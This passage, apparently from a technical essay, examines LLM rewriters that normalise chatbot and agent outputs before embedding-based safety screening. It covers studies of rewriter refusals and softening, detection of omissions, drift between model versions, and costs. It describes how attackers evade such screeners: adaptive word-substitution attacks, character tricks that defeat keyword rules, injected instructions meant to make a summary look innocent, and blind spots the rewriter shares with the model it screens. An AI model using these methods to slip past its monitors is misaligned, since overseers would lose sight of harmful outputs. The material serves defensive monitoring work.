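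Their main prompt, however, gives GPT-3.5 the correct label and asks for a sentence that the classifier will put in that category. A real screener can't do this because it doesn't know the correct label. Accuracy was 78% without the instruction to correct the classification, and 52.7% with a prompt that asks only for a paraphrase. The 52.7% figure is the most relevant to an ordinary rewriter, and it is still a large improvement on 19.4%. Moraffah and colleagues do not report how purification affects accuracy on unaltered texts.

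One of their examples shows that a topic classifier can label a text correctly even when the rewriter has reversed its explanation. The original news item says that American consumer prices fell because a rise in energy costs had reversed. After the attack and the rewrite, the item attributes the fall to "a significant increase in energy costs", and the classifier correctly labels it as business news. A similar error in a summary of medical advice could change whether the advice is dangerous.

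*Reformulation is All You Need* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares paraphrasing, summarising, and translating into another language and back as ways to purify text. Summarising consistently worked best with the paper's classifiers, and the summary's label breaks any tie between the labels given to the three versions. DiffuseDef purifies the classifier's internal representation of the text instead of the text itself. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), it adds random noise to that representation, removes the noise step by step, and combines several results. This resembles averaging several rewrites but needs no rewritten text.

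*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DiffTextPure, a prompt purifier that changes words at random and then uses a model to restore the text. The restoring model was trained on few harmful requests, so it may turn a harmful request into a more innocent one. This is acceptable or even useful when the text goes to a chatbot, but it would hide the harm from a safety screener.

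### Attackers who know about the rewriter

Moraffah and colleagues ran TextFooler against the classifier alone, then gave the finished texts to GPT-3.5. This is a weak test because TextFooler's word changes exploit small peculiarities in one classifier's scoring, and almost any rewording can disrupt their effect. In the earlier notation, an attacker who does not know about the rewriter looks for a harmful text x that passes the screener without rewriting, so that h(e(x)) is "safe", while an attacker who knows about it looks for one that passes after rewriting, so that h(e(g(x))) is "safe".

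In a harder test, Li and colleagues ran the attack programs against the rewriter and classifier together, so the programs could keep changes that worked despite the rewriting. The results depended heavily on the strength of the attack. When TextFooler could choose from 50 replacements per word instead of 12, the full system's accuracy on IMDB fell from 81.5% to 51.0%. They note that allowing more replacements also damages the meaning of the texts.

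In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) also create new attacked texts for each defence. Their system resembles that of Li and colleagues but leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate model to fill in the blanks. It produces 11 versions of each text, with 30% of the words hidden and refilled. They compare three ways of combining the classifier's results: averaging the scores, reporting the share of versions that received each label, and reporting only the winning label. The table shows accuracy on AG News.

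| Defence | Misspellings (DeepWordBug) | TextFooler, 12 replacements | TextFooler, 50 replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 29.5% | 16.5% |
| Rewriting, average score | 68.9% | 63.9% | 53.5% |
| Rewriting, share of votes | 79.2% | 76.3% | 69.3% |
| Rewriting, winning label only | 87.8% | 85.8% | 84.0% |

Accuracy on unaltered texts stayed between 95.6% and 96.3%, compared with 95.9% without the defence. Accuracy under attack improved greatly, and reporting only the winning label worked much better than the other versions. Since the rewriting is the same in all three versions, a likely reason for the difference is that TextFooler uses small changes in the score to find which replacements bring it closer to success. The winning label alone gives it little to guide its search. An attacker who knew this could build a copy of the system, find a wording that fools the copy, and use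 it on the real one.

Gietz and Kalita also calculate how many changed words the system is guaranteed to withstand under any attack. For a typical AG News item, at the masking rate used in these tests, it is one word, and even that relies on an estimated quantity. Such guarantees are usually cautious, so the system may do better in practice. But with only one word guaranteed, the 84% accuracy measured under attack depends heavily on which attack program was used.

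None of these attack programs was designed to defeat a rewriter. Gupta and colleagues expect their rewriter to be difficult to attack, partly because an attacker can't see its internal scores, but they did not test this, and they advise anyone who uses the rewriter to check.

Testing each text only once can also understate the risk from attackers who can retry. Suppose a harmful text has a 2% chance of getting past both the rewriter and the screener. In a test with one attempt per text, the pipeline would stop about 98% of such attacks. An attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

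In output screening, the likely attacker is a user who tells the chatbot how to word its reply. This user usually can't see the screener's scores and may lose their account after a few failures, so attacks like TextFooler are unrealistically strong in that respect. They are also too weak, because a user can ask for a completely different style or for passages written to mislead the rewriter. A realistic test would let the attacker know how the pipeline works but limit attempts and feedback to what a real user would have.

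### Summaries before clustering

The results are less favourable when the original wording is intact. Petukhova, Matos-Carvalho and Fachada (2024), in *Text Clustering with Large Language Model Embeddings*, clustered 299 scientific abstracts and 333 web pages, each set with four known categories. They then clustered summaries of the same texts, each at most five sentences long, using a different summariser for each embedding model. The table shows how well the clusters matched the known categories, measured by F1.

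| Embedding model | Abstracts, full text | Abstracts, summary | Web pages, full text | Web pages, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85% | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 84% | 81% | 90% | 79% |
| Llama 2 | 44% | 47% | 51% | 25% |
| Falcon | 74% | 40% | 45% | 34% |

Summarising lowered F1 in six of the eight comparisons, and the two gains were 1 and 3 points. Petukhova and colleagues conclude that it gives no consistent benefit and may remove details needed for clustering. They attribute the worst results to the small Llama 2 and Falcon models, which wrote poor summaries. But F1 also fell by 3 and 11 points with GPT-3.5 as the summariser, so weak models don't fully explain the losses.

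Summarising sometimes made the clusters neater but less accurate. The *silhouette score*, a common measure of neatness, runs from −1 to 1 and is high when texts are much closer to their own cluster than to the next one. For the web pages summarised by Llama 2, it rose from 0.14 to 0.55 while F1 fell by half. An operator who tuned a rewriter to produce compact, well-separated clusters could therefore make screening worse without noticing.

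*ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), which groups 1,891 machine-learning papers by their type of idea, compared embeddings of four descriptive fields for each paper with embeddings of the same fields rewritten to remove the subject area. At one setting, the silhouette scores were almost identical, at 0.586 for the original fields and 0.584 for the rewritten ones. The clustering program left 35.7% of papers without a cluster when it used the original fields and 47.7% with the rewritten ones. There were no correct answers to check the groups against, so the rewritten fields may still have produced more useful groups.

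Hodoscope's reviewers were looking for types of behaviour, and its summaries probably helped on SWE-bench because the prompt told the rewriter to leave out names that tie an action to one project. Petukhova and colleagues were looking for topics and asked only for a concise summary of the key points. Abstracts are already summaries, so shortening them removes few distractions and may remove words that identify the topic. Rewriting is likely to improve safety screening mainly when the prompt removes variation known to mislead the screener.

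### Rewriting posts before matching them to fact-checks

Fact-checkers try to recognise when a new social media post repeats a version of a claim they have already checked, which is very similar to matching AI outputs with known harmful cases. In *claim normalisation*, a model first rewrites the post as a short, plain claim, which the system then embeds and compares with earlier fact-checks.

In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse this matching of claims to fact-checks gets when people edit a claim. They used GPT-4o to edit tweets in ways common on social media, then discarded edits that no longer fitted the original fact-check. They compared the rankings for the original and edited tweets using *mean average precision*, which is high when the right fact-checks appear near the top.

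Edits hurt small embedding models most. One small model lost up to 15.8 points when tweets contained typing errors, 11.4 points when they were in Jamaican Patois, and 35.4 points when they were all in capitals. A large embedding model based on the language model Mistral-7B lost at most 2.9 points on the same tweets. A rewriter that corrected spelling and converted dialect into standard English could therefore help a small embedding model much more than a large one.

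One of the edits, in which GPT-4o reworded the tweets, comes close to a direct test of rewriting. The rewording often made the tweets easier to match to fact-checks, although the researchers had tried it because other work found that it can make false claims harder to detect. With the most heavily reworded tweets, precision rose by 5.3 and 4.4 points for two small models and by 0.7 points for the large one. This may be because GPT-4o's wording is closer to the style of the fact-checks than the original tweets were.

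These gains may be overstated, because GPT-4o had access to the correct fact-check while it rewrote each tweet and may have reused words from it. A rewriter in actual use would not have the fact-check. Moraffah and colleagues' main prompt has a similar problem, because it includes the correct label.

Training the embedding model seems to provide part of the same benefit as rewording. Rewording raised one model's precision by 1.8 points before the researchers trained the model on examples from the same collection of tweets, but lowered its precision by 1.7 points afterwards. This fits the theoretical result that processing helps less when a classifier has plenty of suitable training data.

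Magomere and colleagues also report that remedies improved matching by up to 17 points on familiar data and 10 points on new data. These figures cover changes made both in training and at search time, so they do not measure the effect of rewriting alone.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested how well an embedding screener recognises reworded AI outputs with and without a second model rewriting them first. Hodoscope's comparison uses embeddings of AI behaviour but no deliberate rewording. The purification studies include deliberate changes, but to reviews, news and other texts unrelated to safety, and most of those changes replace or misspell single words. The fact-check study uses embeddings and realistic edits, but people wrote the posts.

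An operator could run the missing test with a set of harmful and harmless outputs and several faithful rewordings of each. Two screeners would use the same embedding model, one on the raw text and the other on the normalised text. Each would need training examples or stored cases in its own format. The operator would set both thresholds to give the same false-positive rate, then compare the screeners' recall separately for original and reworded outputs. The measured recall figures would replace the invented ones in the break-even example.

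The test would have to be fairly large. With 100 harmful outputs, a recall of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so a real difference of 5 points could easily go undetected. With 1,000, the standard error is about 1.3 points. Several rewordings of the same output do not count as independent cases, because a rewriter that misses the danger in one is likely to miss it in the others.

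## How the rewriter fails

A refusal to summarise a text is usually easy to notice, but a fluent summary that leaves out one dangerous sentence is much harder to notice because it looks like any other summary. Most of the evidence on rewriting errors comes from summaries of conversations, court rulings, medical records and scientific papers. No comparable audit of single chatbot replies rewritten for safety screening appears to exist.

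### Missing requests and details

Tamkin and colleagues had human reviewers check whether Claude's summaries in Clio accurately reflected 200 conversations, half chosen at random and half with a last turn that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. The reviewers accepted 96% of the summaries (93% for the random conversations and 98% for the flagged ones). The main error was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests, though Claude typically kept any that were more harmful.

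These results are encouraging, but the sample was small. Two errors in 100 flagged conversations are consistent with a true error rate of about 0.2% to 7%, and the gap between 93% and 98% could be due to chance. Anthropic's existing tools had already flagged these conversations as potentially harmful, so the harm in them was probably fairly obvious. The rewriter may do worse on conversations that those tools miss, which is where better screening would help most.

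The 98% also doesn't measure the share of harmful content that survives rewriting, which the break-even example depended on. A reviewer could reasonably accept "Explains how to take a medicine" as an accurate summary of the reply that recommended ten times the safe dose. Experts who assessed AI answers to research questions for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) described similar gaps, where an answer had the right general concepts but lacked procedural details or parameters. They thought subtle omissions could be as harmful as major ones because the answer still looks informative enough.

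### Checking for omissions

Language models are bad at judging whether a summary is complete. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested this on AI-written notes of medical consultations. Rewording the question, changing its scope, having several judges vote and automatically searching for a better prompt all failed to make the judges usable. More reasoning helped, but the judges were still worse at noticing missing facts than at verifying the ones present.

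Reversing the question worked much better. The most transparent method lists the facts in the consultation and checks whether the note contains each one. For the fraudulent bank email, it would check whether the summary mentions that the sender poses as the bank and whether it mentions the request for passwords. A single optimised prompt based on the same idea caught more faulty notes at about a tenth of the cost. Both methods still failed when a note omitted a fact in one place but included it elsewhere. This should matter little for a two-line summary, but it could matter for a record whose fields overlap.

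A model that can list the important facts in an output could have put them in the normalised text. Checking the normalised text against such a list is therefore most useful on a sample of outputs, where it can show what kind of fact the rewriter tends to omit when following its instruction. The operator can then add a field for that kind of fact.

The operator also has to decide which facts are important. *OmitEHR* (2026), which looks for omissions in summaries of hospital records, treats this as a separate prediction. It learns from clinicians' own summaries how likely a clinician would be to include each sentence, then checks whether the AI summary covers it. A safety team could train a similar model on its reviewers' notes about past cases, but it would probably overlook kinds of detail that the reviewers had never thought to write down.

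*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) describes a way to test for one particular fact without asking a judge. It replaces the fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measures how much less likely the same summary becomes. In simplified form, the measure is

D = ln P(summary | original text) − ln P(summary | altered text)

Suppose the altered bank email asks customers to confirm an appointment instead of their passwords. If the summary mentions passwords, a language model might assign that word a probability of 0.5 given the original email and 0.005 given the altered one, which adds ln(100), or about 4.6, to D. The summary "Wrote an email to a bank's customers" is about equally likely in both cases, so D is close to zero, which reveals the omission. The operator needs access to the model's token probabilities and still has to choose which fact to change.

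### Refusals

Most rewriters are general-purpose models with safety training, which may treat a request to summarise harmful text as harmful in itself. Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024), in *More Room for Language*, report that some models refused to paraphrase Wikipedia articles on subjects such as the development of nuclear bombs. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes refusals to rephrase toxic posts even though the purpose was to remove the toxicity. Some refusals persisted after a second, more detailed prompt.

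Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, asked five open models to summarise and translate 100 passages from rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, most of them about sexual offences or crimes against children. They used combinations of German, French, Italian and English, and ran each request three times. The table shows how often a model refused, and how often it did the task but added a warning about the content.

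| Model | Refused to summarise | Refused to translate | Warning added to summary | Warning added to translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

The choice of model matters a great deal. The researchers selected the most severe passages, so ordinary traffic would produce far fewer refusals, but severe cases are the important ones for safety screening. If the pipeline embeds a refusal as if it were a summary, the screener receives harmless text in place of some of the worst outputs.

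A rewriter can refuse to process harmful text, as has happened in a similar pipeline that uses translation. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from Meta, tests translating social media posts and other comments into English before a classifier checks them for toxicity. In 13 of 16 languages, the best such pipeline beat the best classifier that worked on the original language and had not been trained on similar data. But when Llama 3.1 did the translating, its refusals kept some toxic text from reaching the classifier. Training the translator further on translation examples lowered the refusal rate in every language. It also improved the screening results in 11 of 17 languages, mostly ones with plenty of training data.

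### Detecting and using refusals

Searching for standard phrases is a poor way to find refusals, especially with newer models. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical, whereas newer models varied their wording and gave reasons. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that a language model recognised refusals to edit offensive posts better than keyword matching. But a model used as a checker can also fail, as in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, where the provider's content filter blocked the judge from labelling some of the examples.

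A fixed output format makes many refusals easy to detect. If every valid record has a "Task" line and a category from a fixed list, ordinary software can reject a reply that has neither. This check misses a refusal that fits the format, such as a record in which every field reads "unknown", so the operator should also count "unknown" answers.

The rewriter refuses harmful text more often than harmless text, so a refusal is also a useful warning. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, and the rewriter refuses 7% of those and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then refuses about 107 outputs, 7 of them harmful. Reviewers who checked the refused outputs would find that about one in 15 was harmful, compared with one in 1,000 across all outputs. If the pipeline discarded the refused outputs instead, its recall could not exceed 93%.

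Repeating a refused request sometimes works, because refusals are partly random. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute 27% of the variation in their results to random sampling and the rest to stable differences between prompts, so many refused texts would probably fail again. A one-sentence system prompt identifying the user as a court halved Llama 3.3's refusal rate on a selection of difficult and ordinary requests. Clio's prompt similarly includes an explanation that monitoring requires specific descriptions of harmful conversations.

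Writing the instruction in the language of the passage, rather than the language of the requested output, multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 1.6 for Llama 3.3 and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. An operator who wants English summaries of German outputs should therefore probably write the instruction in English.

A more drastic remedy is *abliteration*, which alters a model's weights to remove the internal pattern associated with refusing. It cut Llama 3.3's refusals from 6.8% to zero, but made the model much more willing to carry out harmful requests. That is less dangerous in a rewriter that takes no requests from users, provided nobody else can access the model.

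### Softened summaries

Softening is harder to detect than refusal because the result looks like a normal summary and may be literally true. For example, "Wrote a security notice to a bank's customers" correctly describes the form of a fraudulent email but hides the fraud. Wuhrmann and colleagues had three AI judges score each output. The judges agreed almost perfectly on refusals but could not score softening consistently, so the researchers dropped the softening measure.

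Softening may partly explain why Clio identified the right topic for only 84% of invented harmful conversations, compared with 94% of ordinary ones. But Claude both wrote and summarised those conversations, so we cannot tell from this test whether its evasiveness affected the summaries or the conversations. Conversations written by people would be a better test.

A test of nine models on translation and other ordinary tasks suggests that rewriting often removes harmful meaning. The test, reported in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), used 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories. On average, 51% of responses to translation requests were harmful. The paper treats these responses as safety failures, arguing that models should use moral judgment about the material they process. But a safety rewriter needs to preserve harmful meaning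 so that the screening can detect it. Training that makes chatbots more cautious with harmful material could therefore make them worse rewriters.

A rewriter can also add its own warnings, more often in some languages than in others. When Gemma 4 translated court passages, it added a warning to 41% of the English translations and 20% of the Italian ones. A screener trained on such output may learn to treat the warning as a sign of harm. It would then perform worse if the operator changed the language or switched to a rewriter that adds no warnings.

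An operator can test for softening by using harmful outputs that people have already summarised bluntly in one line. The screener scores both the human summary and the rewriter's version of each output. Consistently lower harm scores for the rewriter's versions suggest that the rewriter softens or omits the harm. The test covers only harms that someone has written an example of. Its results also depend on the screener, which may give similar scores to "security notice" and "fraudulent security notice".

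### Invention and overgeneralisation

A rewriter can also add content. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Claude could invent details in its summaries, misinterpret slang or miss sarcasm. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* raises the possibility of a model expanding on harmful material from its own knowledge. In a screening pipeline, such additions could make a vague and useless answer about weapons look like working instructions.

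Overgeneralisation is a common error in summaries. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases. Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and newer models tended to do worse.

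These rates may not apply to short descriptions of chatbot replies, which contain fewer general claims than research summaries. But a rewriter could easily drop conditions from advice in the same way. If a chatbot writes that two medicines are safe together only under a doctor's supervision, the summary "Says that the two medicines are safe together" makes a careful answer look dangerous and may cause a false alarm. A separate field for conditions and warnings would make this less likely. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest lowering the sampling temperature.

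### Testing whether the summary follows from the source

The usual check for invented content is an *entailment* model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another. The software splits the summary into separate claims, compares each claim with every passage of the raw text, and keeps the best match. The summary's score is that of its least supported claim:

support = minimum over claims c of (maximum over passages p of P(c follows from p))

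Suppose the rewriter describes the fraudulent email as one that impersonates a bank and asks for card numbers. The claim about the bank might score 0.97, but the claim about card numbers might score only 0.08, because the email asks for passwords. The summary's support is the lower of the two scores, so the pipeline rejects the summary if it requires at least 0.5. Averaging the scores would give 0.53 and let the error through.

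An entailment check cannot detect an omission, because a summary that leaves out the dangerous part of a reply can still follow from the reply. Many softened summaries pass too, because they also follow from the reply. Checking whether the whole raw text follows from the summary would not help, since even a good summary leaves out most of the text.

The check can also reject correct summaries. If the rewriter replaces a drug's street name with the ordinary one, a smaller entailment model may fail to match the two names and flag the ordinary one as invented. The operator should read some rejected summaries before concluding that the rewriter is unreliable.

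### A similarity floor and a fallback to raw text

A check that takes less compute is to embed both the raw and normalised text and calculate their cosine similarity. If the similarity is below a set minimum, the pipeline screens the raw text instead. This should catch unrelated summaries and many standard refusals.

The similarity floor depends on the kind of rewriting. Samuel and colleagues had a small Mistral model paraphrase Wikipedia articles as freely as possible without changing the meaning. With the embedding model Clio uses, the average similarity between original and paraphrase was 0.88. One-line summaries will usually have lower similarities because they leave out much of the original. The operator can measure the similarity for a few hundred rewrites that people have approved and set the floor so that, for example, 2% of them fall below it. With 100,000 outputs, the pipeline would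 send roughly 2,000 acceptable rewrites to the fallback.

A refusal can pass this check if it names the subject. When Llama 2 refused to paraphrase an article about Adolf Hitler, its reply mentioned Hitler, so its similarity to the article was probably fairly high. The check also misses small but important errors, because a changed number or a reversed instruction may barely change the embedding.

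Long conversations need a different version of the check. The embedding of a summary of the main topic may be close to that of the whole conversation even if the summary omits a short request about something else. Such omissions were Clio's most common error. The operator can instead embed each passage separately and find its closest sentence in the summary. A passage with no close match may have been wrongly omitted, but it may also be small talk that the rewriter was right to leave out, so this version will cause more unnecessary fallbacks.

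Falling back to the raw text requires a separate screener, with a threshold and stored cases suited to raw text. This screener is sensitive to wording, which is the problem that rewriting was meant to solve. In the earlier invented example, the rewriter lost the harmful content in 4% of harmful outputs, and overall recall was 84.5%. Suppose the checks detect half of those losses, and the raw screener has a recall of 75% because half of the harmful outputs are reworded. The fallback then adds 0.02 × 0.75, or 1.5 percentage points, and raises overall recall to 86%. If the rewriter lost the harmful content in 10% of harmful outputs, the fallback would raise overall recall from 79.2% to about 83%.

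### A new version of the rewriter

A new model version may write longer summaries, choose different words or refuse different texts, even if the operator's instruction stays the same. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 was particularly likely to refuse requests as too long or complex, while GPT-5 more often objected to unverifiable claims about real people and events. An operator who switched between them might therefore lose a different set of outputs to refusals.

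Changes in the rewriter's wording also shift similarity scores, and a small shift can greatly change how many harmful outputs a fixed threshold catches. Suppose the similarity between a new harmful summary and its closest stored case follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.03. A threshold of 0.90 then catches about 91% of harmful outputs. If a new version of the rewriter words its summaries differently and the mean falls to 0.91, the same threshold catches only about 63%. No error message appears, and operators could mistake the drop in flags for a drop in harmful outputs.

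The simplest precaution is to use a fixed version of the model. Clio's published settings specify a dated release of Claude 3 Haiku, so the model's behaviour should not change without notice. But providers eventually withdraw old versions, so the operator still needs a way to test a replacement.

An operator can use a fixed set of reference texts to test a new version of the rewriter before switching to it. The operator runs both versions on the same harmful and harmless outputs, regenerates the stored cases with the new version, sets a new threshold, and compares recall at the same false-positive rate. If the provider can change the model without notice, the operator should also run the reference set regularly. These tests won't detect changes on kinds of text missing from the set, so it helps to add newly discovered cases and monitor summary length, refusal rate and flag rate on ordinary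 traffic.

An instruction that suits one model may also need rewriting for another. In *Enmo Safety*, Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026) developed extra safety instructions for chat models, some meant to prevent needless refusals, by testing them on Claude Haiku 4.5. When they gave the same instructions to GPT-5.3-Codex, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.3% to 10.7%. The overall difference was not statistically significant, but the rise appeared on every set of harmful requests.

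The researchers later accepted a new instruction only if it made neither model less safe on test prompts. They rejected one version because of one extra unsafe answer, but it then had the best safety results for GPT-5.3-Codex on new prompts. An operator with a small reference set could easily make the same mistake, or accept a worse rewriter because of a few lucky results.

### Text that influences its own summary

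A language model receives the operator's instruction and the text to summarise as one sequence of tokens, so it may also follow instructions in the text. A user can influence how a chatbot words its reply, and an agent's actions may include web pages or emails that other people wrote. Someone who knows about the rewriter has a reason to try to make its summary look innocent.

The first defence is *spotlighting*, which means marking the text clearly as data. Khan and colleagues put the text between labelled markers and told the model to treat everything between them as material to process. Their test closely resembled the rewriter's job, because each model had to summarise a customer's message in one sentence, and some messages contained instructions for the model. In one round, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 10% of these instructions without protection and none with a system that included spotlighting.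 In a later round, spotlighting alone reduced the rate to zero for all six models.

Each model in the later round summarised about 50 such messages, so finding no failures is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The messages also came from a public dataset, and nobody had adapted them to defeat this defence. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) cites recent studies in which adaptive attackers often got past both spotlighting-type defences and detectors. Marking the text is therefore worth doing, but it should not be the only protection.

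Khan and colleagues also found a mistake in how they had measured success. The AI judge had counted GPT-5.3-Codex as following many of the instructions, but in most of those cases the model's summary only mentioned them. After they corrected the judge, the model followed none in the next round, with or without protection. Describing the instruction is the right response for a safety rewriter, because a sentence such as "The reply contains instructions addressed to a summarising program" is accurate and gives the screener an obvious reason to flag the output.

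*Fixed output fields* limit what a manipulated rewriter can produce. Clio's questions about election content allow only "yes" or "no", and its concern rating must be a whole number from 1 to 5. Ordinary software can reject any other answer, but a manipulated rewriter could still choose the wrong permitted one. Overlapping fields can reveal some of these errors, for example when one field gives the harm as "none" and another mentions a request for passwords.

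The operator can also restrict the rewriter, which needs no tools, internet access or memory of earlier texts. If it handles each output in a separate call, the worst result of manipulation is one misleading summary. Liu and colleagues note that isolation and similar measures are often effective for agents, but are expensive and can interfere with legitimate work. These measures should be much cheaper for a rewriter, which only reads one text and writes another.

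### Detecting manipulated text

Another option is to look for suspicious instructions before rewriting, but keyword rules are easy to defeat. In tests by Khan and colleagues, such rules flagged 38.7% of all harmful or manipulative prompts, but simple changes to the spelling or characters reduced this to 0.4%. Converting unusual characters back to ordinary ones before applying the rules raised the rate to 45.8%.

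Liu and colleagues use embeddings to judge each sentence in context. Many harmless texts contain instructions, such as recipes, so the sentence alone is often not enough. Their detector combines two vectors:

e(sentence) and e(request + whole text) − e(request + text without the sentence)

The second vector represents how much the sentence changes the meaning of the whole. A line about oven temperature fits a recipe but would change the embedding of a bank statement in an unexpected way. The researchers also trained the detector on paraphrased examples to make it less sensitive to wording. In tests with AI agents, the detector protected better than earlier defences, interfered less with legitimate tasks, or both. More training on paraphrases improved security but tended to make the agents less useful.

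Their system deletes suspicious sentences before the agent reads the text. A safety pipeline should keep them, because deleting them would create omissions that screening is supposed to avoid. It can instead send the complete raw text to a reviewer or to the raw-text screener.

Comparing the summary with the raw text is a useful last defence because it doesn't depend on recognising the manipulation. If the rewriter produces an innocent summary of something the text doesn't contain, the entailment check or the similarity floor may reject it. An embedding model or a small entailment classifier doesn't follow instructions as a chatbot does, so it should be harder to manipulate, but a large language model used as the checker could be vulnerable to the same text as the rewriter. None of these comparisons reliably catches a true but incomplete summary, so the operator should also have people check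 some summaries against the original outputs.

### Blind spots shared with the first model

A rewriter from the same model family as the first model may miss the same kinds of harm. The first model's safety training worsens this problem because it removes most of the harmful outputs that the family can detect, so a larger share of those that remain are ones the rewriter may also miss.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose users make 1,000 harmful requests, and 20 of them involve a type of harm that the model family doesn't recognise. The first model answers all 20, but refuses 95% of the other 980 and answers only 49. The screener then has to find 69 harmful outputs, and 20 of them (29%) involve the unrecognised type of harm. If the rewriter were tested on the original mix of requests, only 2% of the cases would involve it.

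The operator should therefore test the rewriter on harmful outputs that the first model has actually produced, as well as on examples written for the test. Using a rewriter from another developer may also help. Khan and colleagues apply a similar rule in their experiments, never letting a model judge its own answers, but Clio uses one Claude model to summarise conversations with another. The audit of Clio's summaries found few errors on flagged conversations, but it would not have included a harm that both Claude and Anthropic's other safety tools had missed.

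Models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so switching to another developer's model may not remove every shared blind spot. Reports from users and outside researchers can reveal cases that none of the models recognised. Reading raw outputs at random is much less efficient. If one output in 1,000 is harmful and 29% of those fall in the blind spot, reviewers would have to read about 3,400 outputs, on average, to find one that the models missed.

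## Cost, delay and private information

The rewriter is usually the most expensive automated stage of the pipeline, because a language model has to read every output in full. Embedding and comparing the short texts it produces costs very little.

### What the rewriter costs

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, of which $45.00 (92%) was for the summaries. Claude 3 Haiku, which wrote the summaries, had a list price of $0.25 per million input tokens, so reading the conversations cost about $25. The other $20 was presumably for reading the instructions again for each conversation and writing the summaries.

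Newer small models can cost more. Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, four times the prices of Claude 3 Haiku. At those prices the summaries would cost $180. If the other steps' costs stayed the same, the whole run would cost about $184, or just under a fifth of a cent per conversation. A service with a million conversations a day would pay about $1,800 a day for summaries.

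These figures assume one summary per finished conversation. Screening every reply costs more, because the rewriter needs the earlier part of the conversation each time. If a conversation has T exchanges of L tokens each, the rewriter reads

L + 2L + … + TL = L × T × (T + 1) / 2

tokens in total. For ten exchanges of 100 tokens, that is 5,500 tokens instead of 1,000, and the rewriter also reads its instruction and writes a summary ten times. At Haiku 4.5 prices, 100,000 such conversations would cost about $1,350. The operator could save money by giving the rewriter only the latest exchange and the previous summary, but then a detail missing from one summary would be missing from all the later ones.

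Human review can cost more than the rewriting. If a reviewer earns $45 an hour and spends two minutes on each flag, a false alarm costs $1.50. Summarising 100,000 conversations for $180 would then pay for itself if it prevented 120 false alarms, a fall of only 0.12 percentage points in the false-positive rate. But a rewriter that adds false harmful details could increase review costs by more than the cost of running it.

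### Why most of this screening happens afterwards

Holding a reply back until the whole pipeline has run can cause a long delay. Suppose the chatbot takes 10 seconds to write 500 tokens, and the rewriter, embedding model and screener then take 1 second in total. A user who would normally start reading almost at once has to wait 11 seconds. A faster rewriter would barely help, because the chatbot takes 10 of those seconds to write the reply.

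The operator could instead screen the reply in five parts of 100 tokens. The first part would appear after 3 seconds and another every 2 seconds after that. But if the rewriter reread the reply from the start for each part, it would read 1,500 tokens instead of 500. A flag on the third part would also come after the user had received the first two. This might be acceptable for the fraudulent bank email if the request for passwords came near the end, but it would work badly for instructions that become recognisably dangerous only after most of the steps have appeared.

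Delay matters less for agents, since usually nobody is reading the output as it is produced. An extra second before each of 100 actions adds less than two minutes to a run.

Clio and Hodoscope both work on finished records, partly because running them in real time would add delay and partly because they need many records at once. Another reason is that some misuse, such as the spam network that Clio found, includes no single reply that a real-time screener should block.

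To review conversations later, the operator has to store them or something derived from them. Users tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and unreleased products, so it matters who can read these records.

### The privacy case for summaries

A summary can describe a conversation without identifying the people involved. An analyst who reads "Asks for help with a divorce settlement" doesn't learn whose divorce it is. Summaries also reduce staff's exposure to distressing material, which Tamkin and colleagues mention as a separate concern about human review.

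Clio has four layers of privacy protection. Clio first instructs the rewriter to leave out private information, then discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. It gives the same instruction to the model that names the remaining clusters. Finally, another model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues define private information to include anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees.

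In an audit of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions that analysts see. A screener that scores outputs one at a time doesn't form clusters, so it has only the protection that summarising provides. At the 1.5% rate, a million conversations would produce about 15,000 summaries containing private information.

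When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it keeps small clusters and skips the final privacy audit because it wants to find the accounts that break its rules. It relies instead on restricting access to the results. The zero in the audit therefore applies to Clio as a research tool and is weak evidence of how well Clio protects privacy when used for safety.

### An attack on Clio's summaries

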